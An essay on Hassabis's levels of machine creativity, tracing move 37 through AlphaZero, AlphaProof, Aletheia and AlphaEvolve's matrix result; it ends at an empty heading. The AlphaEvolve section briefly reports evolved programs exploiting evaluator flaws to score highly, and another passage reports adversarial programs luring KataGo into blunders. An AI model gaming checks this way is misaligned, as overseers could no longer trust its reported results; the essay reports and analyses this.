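# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on Move 37 and Machine Creativity

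## What was move 37, and why does Hassabis call it extrapolation?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sorts machine creativity into three levels. The lowest is interpolation, in which a program blends or averages the examples it knows, as when an image generator trained on a million photographs of cats produces another cat. The second is extrapolation, in which a program goes beyond every known example while keeping to the rules and the goal that people gave it. Hassabis's usual example is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake. The highest level is invention, at which a machine would come up with Go itself rather than a new way to play it.

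Hassabis led DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, until August 2026, when he became Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

The scheme dates from 2023 at the latest. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces all three levels to a panel that year at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Hassabis may well have had them earlier. In September 2018 he gave a lecture on creativity and scientific discovery at the Royal Academy in London, according to its sponsor, the Rothschild Foundation (2018). Saumarez Smith's blog post from the next morning, *Demis Hassabis*, describes a contrast between chess computers and the unexpected moves of the newer Go programs, but doesn't mention three levels. This is only one paragraph by one listener,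 so it is weak evidence of whether Hassabis had the scheme by then.

The label "extrapolation" matters because Google DeepMind presents its later systems for proving theorems and finding algorithms as successors to AlphaGo. Whether the label fits move 37 depends on what AlphaGo learned from human players and what it added.

### How AlphaGo picks a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, for a reinforcement learning class at Cornell, Dean (2026) calculates that this makes a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes. Hassabis usually quotes 10¹⁷⁰, which is the number of possible board positions rather than paths through them. No computer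 can search through either number of possibilities, so a Go program has to pick out the few worth considering.

AlphaGo relied on two neural networks for this. The policy network takes in a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players on an online Go server. With this training alone, it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that used no deep learning and rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

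DeepMind then trained the policy network through self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game an update made its choices more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After more than a million games, the improved policy won 85% of the time against Pachi. DeepMind had it play itself another 30 million times, took a single position from each game, and trained a second network, the value network, to predict from that position who went on to win. The value network therefore estimates how often the self-play policy would win against a copy of itself. Ideally it would estimate the chance of winning against the best possible opponent, but nobody has data on that.

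During a match AlphaGo looks ahead by tree search. It runs a great many simulations, each of which walks down the tree of possible moves to a position that the search has not yet examined, scores that position, and passes the score back up to every move along the path. The score mixes the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a small, fast policy plays out to the end. On the way down, in each position s, the search picks the move a for which this sum is largest:

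Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through the move. N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, and ΣN is the total for all moves from that position. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, called its "prior", and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations.

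A made-up example shows how the search can end up choosing an unlikely move. Suppose scores run from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win, an untried move starts at Q = 0, and c = 2. The natural move has a prior of 0.6 and keeps averaging 0.10, while the odd move has a prior of 0.001. At first every simulation goes to the natural move, but its bonus shrinks as its own count grows, while the odd move's bonus grows with √(ΣN). After 3,600 simulations, the natural move's total is 0.10 + 2 · 0.6 · 60 / 3,601, just under 0.12. The odd move's total is 0 + 2 · 0.001 · 60 / 1, which is 0.12, so the search tries it for the first time. If the position after it scores −0.2, the odd move's total drops to about −0.14 and the search returns to the natural move. If the position scores 0.4, the total rises to about 0.46, and every further simulation goes to the odd move as long as its average stays high.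 After about 3,600 more simulations, it has more simulations than the natural move, and AlphaGo plays it.

So the prior determines how long the search takes to first try a move, and after that the search relies on the scores. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the odd move in this example would need about 262,000 simulations before the search tried it once. The search tries strange moves sooner when the ordinary ones look mediocre. If the natural move averaged 0 instead of 0.10, the search would try the odd move after about 6,000 simulations.

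This is also the best argument for Hassabis calling the move extrapolation. The human examples affect AlphaGo's search mainly through P. The averages in Q come from self-play and looking ahead, and with enough simulations Q can outweigh P.

### Game two

Lee and AlphaGo played their second game in Seoul on March 10, 2016. AlphaGo played black, and its 19th stone, the 37th move of the game, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, called it "creative" and "unique". Dean recounts that the commentators in the documentary *AlphaGo* almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and resigned after 211 moves.

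AlphaGo won the match four games to one. It lost game four after Lee played an unexpected move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo's play deteriorated. The team cancelled its sightseeing to look for a bug but found none. In IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), team member Ioannis Antonoglou attributed the loss to Lee's ingenuity.

DeepMind's engineers examined the program after move 37 and reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. Dean traces the figure to the imitation policy, the version of the policy network trained only on human games, and adds that the same network proposed moves to the search. That account follows DeepMind's January 2016 paper in *Nature*, which describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo before the match against Lee in Seoul,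 so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the imitation policy still supplied the priors in that match.

If the attribution is right, the figure measures how surprising the move was by the standards of strong human players. With 36 stones down, about 325 points were open, so a player choosing at random would have played move 37 about thirty times as often as the network's estimate for a strong human. Strong players were avoiding the move, but they also avoid hundreds of terrible moves, which get tiny probabilities too. A low probability also doesn't prove that nobody had ever played something similar. Move 37 stands out from other unlikely moves because AlphaGo chose it after examining it in its search, and went on to win.

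It is less clear how much the move contributed to the win, and Hassabis's claims about this have grown stronger over time. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he gave move 37 as an example of "novel creative strategies" and made no claim about its effect on the game. A few months later, in his Cambridge lecture, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI* (2025), he said the move settled game two in AlphaGo's favour a hundred moves later. In his anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he wrote that it "proved to be decisive" because the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later.

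Commentary from 2016 only partly supports the view that move 37 was decisive. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who reviewed the game, admired the shoulder hit but called Lee's answer to it "exquisite". An thought control changed hands several times before the endgame, and he singled out moves 151, 157 and 159 as brilliant. Lee, by contrast, never felt that he was leading. Hassabis said at the time that AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the middle of the game, which would be around move 105. That is at least as consistent with an advantage built up over many moves as with a single decisive one. A proper test would use a modern Go program to compare the position after move 37 with the position after the best ordinary alternative. Without such a test, it is safe to call move 37 surprising and good, but not decisive.

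The retellings also differ on where AlphaGo's skill came from, which matters more for the label "extrapolation". On the Nobel slides, AlphaGo masters Go by playing against itself, with no mention of human games. In the Cambridge lecture, Hassabis describes a training loop that starts from random play and applies it to both AlphaGo and its successors, although the program that played Lee had started from 30 million human moves. In the 2026 essay, Hassabis includes the human games. He is right to include them, because a program that first learns to imitate people and then plays moves they avoid is a much clearer case of going beyond the examples than a program that never saw any.

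### What AlphaZero added

DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero (2017), which used no human games, and AlphaZero (2018), which applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. A sceptic could still say that move 37 was an odd blend of human moves that happened to work, but these later programs make it hard to say the same of Go programs in general.

Hassabis described their training loop at Cambridge. Version one starts with the rules and plays at random. It plays, say, 100,000 games against itself, which DeepMind uses to train version two to predict the likely moves in a position and the likely winner. The two versions then play a 100-game match. If version two wins by a clear margin, 55% in his example, it replaces version one and produces the next, slightly better batch of games. After 17 or 18 rounds, within about a day, the program is stronger than the world champion.

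AlphaZero's chess looked foreign even to people used to computers. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, described a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth, while Stockfish, then the top conventional chess engine, rated its own position as winning. AlphaZero had traded material for room to move. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, later named the program as an influence.

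Budd and Scarfe think this rules out recombination as an explanation, since nobody gave these programs any ideas to recombine. They also point out that much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search, and that it plays far worse when it relies on the network alone. That suggests the novelty of move 37 may also have come from the networks and search together. In his essay, Hassabis names AlphaProof, which proves theorems, as the most direct descendant of this architecture.

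### Was it creative?

Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." His first description was still accurate. In the documentary, one of AlphaGo's engineers calls it "really a very, very simple program," and Dean basically agrees. Lee was judging the move while the engineer was describing the mechanism, so both can be right unless creativity requires a mechanism that nobody can write down.

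Silver also judges creativity by the product. He considers move 37 creative because it lay "outside of the expected way of playing Go" that people had worked out over thousands of years, and because it surprised AlphaGo's makers too. In his view, self-taught AlphaZero came even closer to "the essence of creativity", because no human had supplied any of its insights. Silver was talking about his own programs, but his criterion is close to the standard definition in creativity research, under which something must be original and also effective or valuable.

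One way to check the value is to see whether human players learned anything. In 2023 Shin and colleagues published *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* in *PNAS*. As Budd and Scarfe summarise it, human play became more accurate and more creative after AlphaGo, especially once free superhuman programs let players study the machine's reasoning along with its moves. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the study's own data show a minimal effect on human performance. If that is right, players may have picked up new moves from the machines without getting much better at the game.

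A later result gives the optimists slight support. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, a free program stronger than AlphaGo, by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly on the same terms.

The philosopher Marta Halina, whom Budd and Scarfe quote, defines the kind of creativity that matters as the capacity to solve new problems through a general understanding of the world, applying what one has learned in one domain to another. AlphaGo lacks this capacity, since it cannot play even mild variants of Go without retraining. AlphaZero can learn chess or Go from the rules, but it cannot apply what it learned in one to the other. Silver concedes this limitation in the same interview in which he calls the programs creative, noting that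 if the rules changed, a person would not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play. The disagreement is therefore about what the word "creativity" should require. Halina's objection does not dispute the quality of move 37, but it is a strong reason not to treat the move as an example of a general ability to invent.

Programs that play superhuman Go in the positions that come up in good games can also fail badly in positions that good players never reach. In 2022 a team led by Adam Gleave trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which is a stronger player than AlphaGo and comes from the same family of designs. These programs didn't play Go well, but they won 97% of the time by luring KataGo into strange positions where it made blunders that lost the game. A human expert could learn the trick and use it too. KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding such attacks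 to the self-play so that the program could learn to answer them, but Budd and Scarfe report that the attacks still worked 17.5% of the time. A move like move 37 therefore doesn't show that AlphaGo understood Go the way a master does, only better.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied computers and creativity for decades, drew a distinction that is compatible with most of what both sides claim. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing space of ideas, such as the one defined by the rules of Go. Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Budd and Scarfe call move 37 an authentic creative discovery that originated in AlphaGo, and they class it as exploratory. They say neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero has transformational creativity, because neither can go beyond the rules it was given.

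Boden's pair matches the upper two of Hassabis's levels fairly well, but the criteria differ. Hassabis's "extrapolation" compares a product with the examples that came before it. Move 37 does well by that measure, though the 1 in 10,000 figure shows only that the move was rare, not that it had never been played. Boden's "exploratory" means that the space of possibilities stayed the same, as it clearly did in Seoul, where AlphaGo played on an existing board, under existing rules, with the existing goal of winning. Hassabis accepts that limit, and says that true invention would require a system to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

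## How do AlphaProof and Gemini Deep Think find proofs, and how new are they?

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. It plays in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The position is whatever still needs proving, a move is one proof step (a "tactic"), and AlphaProof wins when nothing is left to prove.

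Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean's mathematics library, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. Given two even numbers a and b, five moves are enough:

| Move | In Lean | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Write a as m + m | `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | a + b is even |
| Write b as n + n | `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | a + b is even |
| Claim that a + b is m + n added to itself | `use m + n` | a + b = (m + n) + (m + n) |
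| Substitute for a and b | `rw [hm, hn]` | (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n) |
| Finish by algebra | `ring` | nothing |

Only the third move needs an idea. `use m` would also be legal, but it would leave a + b = m + m to prove, which is true only when b is zero. The game would then be lost, though Lean would report no error. A player can write any expression after `use`, so the number of possible moves is unlimited, compared with around 250 per turn in Go. AlphaProof therefore uses a language model to propose steps for its tree search.

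### Practice without an opponent

A theorem prover has no opponent, so it can't practise by self-play as AlphaZero did. People have also written far too few problems in Lean to train it on, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model started with about a million problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and produced 80 million formal statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

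AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove each statement. Reinforcement learning rewards each attempt that Lean accepts. It also penalises every step, which favours short proofs, according to *DeepMind's latest*, a news article about the system.

Bad translations do little harm. If the translator mistranslates the example above as "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", AlphaProof can disprove it with 1 + 1 = 2 and learn from the disproof as it would from a proof.

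For the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds a stage that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call "Test-Time RL" in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, their *Nature* paper on the system. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the problem it is stuck on, such as easier special cases, and trains on them before returning to the original. AlphaGo, by contrast, had finished learning before its match in Seoul began.

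### Two Olympiads

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was one point short of gold and the first medal-level result by an AI.

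They had help that students don't get. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a translation error that is harmless in training would have had AlphaProof solving the wrong problem. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to mark the solutions, still called one non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Among responses to the 2024 result, his was about the closest to the reaction to move 37.

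A year later an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general-purpose model, scored 35 points by solving five of the six problems perfectly. It kept to the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students'. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the method only in outline. The model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before answering. DeepMind trained it further with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. Luong and Lockhart don't explain what earned a reward in that training, which matters because Lean can't check a proof written in English.

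Hassabis describes Deep Think differently in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*. He says it converts the problem into a formal mathematical language and then reworks a proof until it is verifiably correct. Luong and Lockhart write that the model operated "end-to-end in natural language", and their diagram places the 2024 result under formal mathematics and the 2025 result under informal mathematics. The two descriptions are incompatible. The announcement is the better evidence, since Luong and Lockhart led the work and present the absence of translation as a main advance over 2024. Hassabis's description fits AlphaProof much better, and he may have mixed up the two systems.

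### From contests to research

Olympiad problems have known answers and short solutions. For research, DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent based on Deep Think. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which Hassabis co-authored, describes how it works. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for flaws and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Separating these jobs helps because the model often detects mistakes in a finished answer that it missed while producing it. But the checker is also a Gemini model and reads proofs in ordinary language, so it can approve a wrong one.

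Feng and colleagues propose a scale for results of this kind. A letter shows how autonomously the AI worked, with H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work. A number shows the mathematical significance, from 0 for negligible novelty through 2 for publishable research to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They rate none of their own results above 2.

Their best autonomous result concerns "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had worked out some of these constants but did not know how to find all of them in closed form. Aletheia found a way without human intervention, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the three did not know well. People posed the question and wrote the final paper. Deep Think on its own failed on all three prompts with similar computing power. Feng's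 own team graded the result A2, though it had also submitted the paper to a journal.

In another project, graded C2, the division of labour was reversed. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted lower bounds for systems in which two types of particle interact. Aletheia supplied the overall strategy, and the two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof. Supplying the strategy is a more interesting contribution than filling in a routine step, but it depended on people who could recognise a good strategy and make it work.

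Successes like these were rare. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 questions that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and experts could reach a definite verdict on 200 of them:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.
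- 13 answered the real question.

Feng and colleagues found that nine of those 13 already had solutions in the literature. They claim four new solutions, though they name five problems when listing them, including one they classify elsewhere as a rediscovery. They grade one of the new solutions A1 and the others A0. One rediscovered problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues say many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

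The rediscoveries raise the possibility that a model that has read much of the mathematical literature may reproduce a proof it has absorbed without any sign of having copied it, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Checking a proof in Lean can certify that it is correct, but can't show where it came from. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, therefore seems wrong to suggest that a formal proof settles whether an AI proved a result or merely retrieved it.

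FirstProof was a better test of this. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six, with no human involvement in producing the solutions. One of the six had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book. The experts, some of them partly affiliated with Google, unanimously accepted five of the solutions, and five out of seven accepted the sixth. Aletheia gave no answer to the other four questions, which is much more useful to a mathematician than a confident wrong answer.

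The figure of six slightly overstates what Aletheia did on its own, because the team ran two versions and used its own expertise to choose the preferred answer to each question. By the experts' majority verdicts, one version alone would have scored four and the other five. The experts judged whether each proof was correct and nearly publishable, not how original it was. Still, these results are hard to explain as retrieval of the finished proofs.

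### A proof that Lean accepts

DeepMind returned to Lean with AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presented the system in May. Gemini drafts a proof in Lean and may leave gaps, marked with a placeholder called "sorry". It revises the draft using Lean's error messages and can call AlphaProof to fill a gap. The full system also keeps a pool of earlier drafts, which other Gemini models rank by how promising they look. It solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

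One of the nine, problem 125, had been open since 1996. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. There are enough pairs for this to be possible, since up to N there are roughly N^0.63 members of A and N^0.5 members of B, which gives about N^1.13 pairs, more than the N numbers to be covered.

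The answer is no, and the proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal. Members of A below 3^m are at most about half of 3^m, because the largest is 1 + 3 + … + 3^(m−1). Members of B below 4^k are at most about a third of 4^k. When 3^m and 4^k are almost equal, sums of these smaller members are at most about five sixths of 3^m, and all other sums are at least about 3^m. This leaves a gap of about one sixth of 3^m that contains no sums. The proof then uses induction to show that the share of numbers up to N that are sums falls toward zero for suitable values of N.

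In one run, Gemini proposed the answer and sketched a proof, but AlphaProof could not prove the main lemma. Gemini labeled the lemma "too monolithic" and split it into three smaller ones, including one about the nearly equal powers, and AlphaProof proved all three. People supplied the Lean version of the question and checked that it matched what Erdős had asked. They had to correct the Lean version once, after the system's first proof exposed an ambiguity in the word "density", and the system then solved the corrected version.

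These results look modest beside what other laboratories have done since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an overview from November 2026, lists Aletheia's work and FirstProof under "small research results". It puts the unit distance problem in a separate category of publishable and important results. An OpenAI model settled that problem, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, in May.

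### How much comes from AlphaGo?

Hassabis's claim that AlphaProof is AlphaGo's most direct descendant is well supported. Both systems have a network that proposes moves, a tree search that examines them, and reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. AlphaProof starts from a language model trained on human writing, so in that respect it is closer to the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol than to the self-taught AlphaZero. It mainly lacks an opponent of its own strength to practise against, and the translated problems and variants make up for that.

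Hassabis says only that Deep Think uses "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". Both systems use reinforcement learning and the general idea of considering several continuations before committing to one. DeepMind hasn't disclosed anything in Deep Think like AlphaGo's tree search, and proofs in English have no equivalent of the rule that determines who won a game of Go. Feng and colleagues cite a team outside DeepMind that also used a loop of writing and checking proofs, and brought GPT-5 and Grok 4, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to gold level on the 2025 Olympiad.

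AlphaProof Nexus allows a more direct comparison, because Tsoukalas and colleagues reran it, with parts removed, on the nine Erdős problems it had solved. Gemini and Lean alone solved all nine. AlphaProof alone, using its tree search, solved none. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic Gemini and Lean version on two of the problems, including problem 125, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. It also uses a relative of AlphaGo's formula for choosing moves to pick which earlier draft to build on. So AlphaGo's methods can still save money on some hard problems, but nothing else in the system could replace the general language model. This makes it harder to trace these proofs back to move 37.

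### Can a proof be more than extrapolation?

Finding these proofs apparently doesn't count as true creativity by Hassabis's definitions, because Lean supplies the rules and someone else has chosen the statement to prove. He told Manyika that true creativity would mean coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and that this is much harder than solving a difficult problem.

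This distinction is slightly odd, because mathematicians sometimes have to invent a theory to answer an existing question. Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using nth roots, and the groups he used to find out became a subject of their own. A machine that did the same would be working toward a goal it was given, yet it would produce something comparable to a new game. Lean allows this, and AlphaProof Nexus may already add its own definitions to a proof.

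DeepMind's results don't come close to that. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents still fail on most Erdős problems and are even further from solving any that would need a lot of new theory. Feng and colleagues attribute their successes to clever technical manipulation or vast knowledge retrieval rather than to what mathematicians would consider genuine creativity, though they acknowledge that the term is subjective. Extrapolation is a fair label for the eigenweights and problem 125, where the systems used existing techniques to go beyond known results, but perhaps not for the rediscovered Erdős solutions.

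In a few cases, the researchers left part of the goal open. For one optimization problem, they left an algorithm's step sizes blank, and AlphaProof Nexus found new step sizes and proved that they gave a better guarantee. It also proved a conjecture about graphs that a program called Graffiti had posed in 1996. Since programs could already pose open questions then, Hassabis's test has to depend on whether mathematicians find the question worth asking.

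## What has AlphaEvolve discovered, and was it a "Move 37 moment"?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini to write and improve computer programs. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis says it had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers).

DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for ways of multiplying matrices, but DeepMind couldn't extend it to other problems. In FunSearch (2023), also from DeepMind, a language model repeatedly rewrote one short Python function, using the best-scoring versions so far as examples. AlphaEvolve does the same with whole files of code, hundreds of lines long, and needs thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions.

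### How the loop works

According to *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person has to provide a working program and an evaluator. The program can be very crude, but the person must mark the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is a program that automatically scores candidate solutions. The person can also add equations, papers or advice.

AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Gemini returns an edit that lists the lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, the evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the result goes into the database for use in later rounds. The database favours high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

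Often the program is a method of searching for a solution rather than the solution itself. A call to Gemini is slow and expensive, but a search program that Gemini has written can try millions of candidates at little cost.

Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve's search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for the best move. In both systems, neural networks propose candidates, and the search concentrates on those that score well. But AlphaEvolve doesn't look ahead through a tree of moves, and it doesn't retrain Gemini, the model that proposes the code, so only its database of programs improves. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero, was much more similar to AlphaGo.

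### Where the method breaks

AlphaEvolve can't work on a problem if someone has to test each candidate by hand, for example in a laboratory. A clear objective is also one of Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem.

The score should also reward small improvements. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, gives the example of arranging cylinders so that each one touches all the others. A count of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without meeting. The team scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

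A program can also exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points. A program can get a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points. The loop can't detect this because the score is its only measure of success, so a person has to find and fix the flaw. AlphaGo didn't have this problem in training, since the rules of Go determine the winner.

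In the white paper's diagram, the person supplies the "What?" and AlphaEvolve supplies the "How?", though in practice people often supply some of the "How?" too. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it, and they credit their best results overall to combining human expertise with computing power.

A small hint can greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, researchers used it to look for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite q-by-q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that sets leaving out about q^1.5 points existed, but not how to build them, and it eventually found several. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant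 factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 100,000 to a million.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his seven products. Here they are for a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

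| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | a11 · (b12 − b22) | 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| p2 | (a11 + a12) · b22 | 3 · 8 = 24 |
| p3 | (a21 + a22) · b11 | 7 · 5 = 35 |
| p4 | (a12 − a22) · (b21 + b22) | (−2) · 15 = −30 |
| p5 | (a11 + a22) · (b11 + b22) | 5 · 13 = 65 |
| p6 | a22 · (b21 − b11) | 4 · 2 = 8 |
| p7 | (a21 − a11) · (b11 + b12) | 2 · 11 = 22 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the answer. Its top row is p5 + p4 − p2 + p6 = 19 and p1 + p2 = 22, and its bottom row is p3 + p6 = 43 and p5 + p7 + p1 − p3 = 50.

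Strassen's method needs more additions than the school method, but it saves work on large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Multiplying two of them takes seven products of blocks, each needing seven multiplications, for a total of 49 compared with 64 by the school method. When larger matrices are repeatedly split into blocks this way, multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications instead of n³.

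AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers from 49 to 48. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they form a valid multiplication method. Programs scored higher for finding methods with fewer multiplications, and for doing so from many random starts. Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve changed how the program adjusted its numbers, added random noise, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values. The improved program then found the 48-multiplication method. Programs evolved this way also beat the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes.

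Saving one multiplication matters in theory because the saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly. The new method then needs about n^2.792 multiplications for n×n matrices. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which take six rounds, it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Halving Strassen's count would take 34 rounds and a matrix with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows. One round saves only 2%, which extra additions or slower memory access can easily cancel out.

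In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubted that the result had much practical value or theoretical interest. He pointed out that the method uses complex numbers even if the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method would need somewhere between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. He also noted that theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are completely impractical.

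Dumas and colleagues soon answered the first objection with a version that uses only rational numbers and still needs 48 multiplications. For any invertible matrix M, A times B equals AM times M⁻¹B. Inserting such pairs changes a method's coefficients but not its number of products, and the three found pairs that remove the complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines the method further.

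### Had someone already done better?

The claim that 49 had stood since Strassen needs a qualification. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick for multiplying a row by a column:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The products a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ can be reused along a whole row or column. For 4×4 matrices, the trick needs 32 multiplications for the 16 entries of the answer, plus 8 for the rows of A and 8 for the columns of B, which also makes 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

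However, multiplying out the brackets gives b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for blocks of numbers, because order matters in matrix multiplication. So Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be applied recursively to blocks, whereas Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can. Novikov and colleagues concede in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but don't work recursively, though they don't name Waksman.

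The objection therefore refutes the simple claim that nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but not the claim about methods that work recursively. A footnote by Dumas and colleagues may be more awkward for DeepMind because it refers to an earlier announcement of a similar result.

### The wider record

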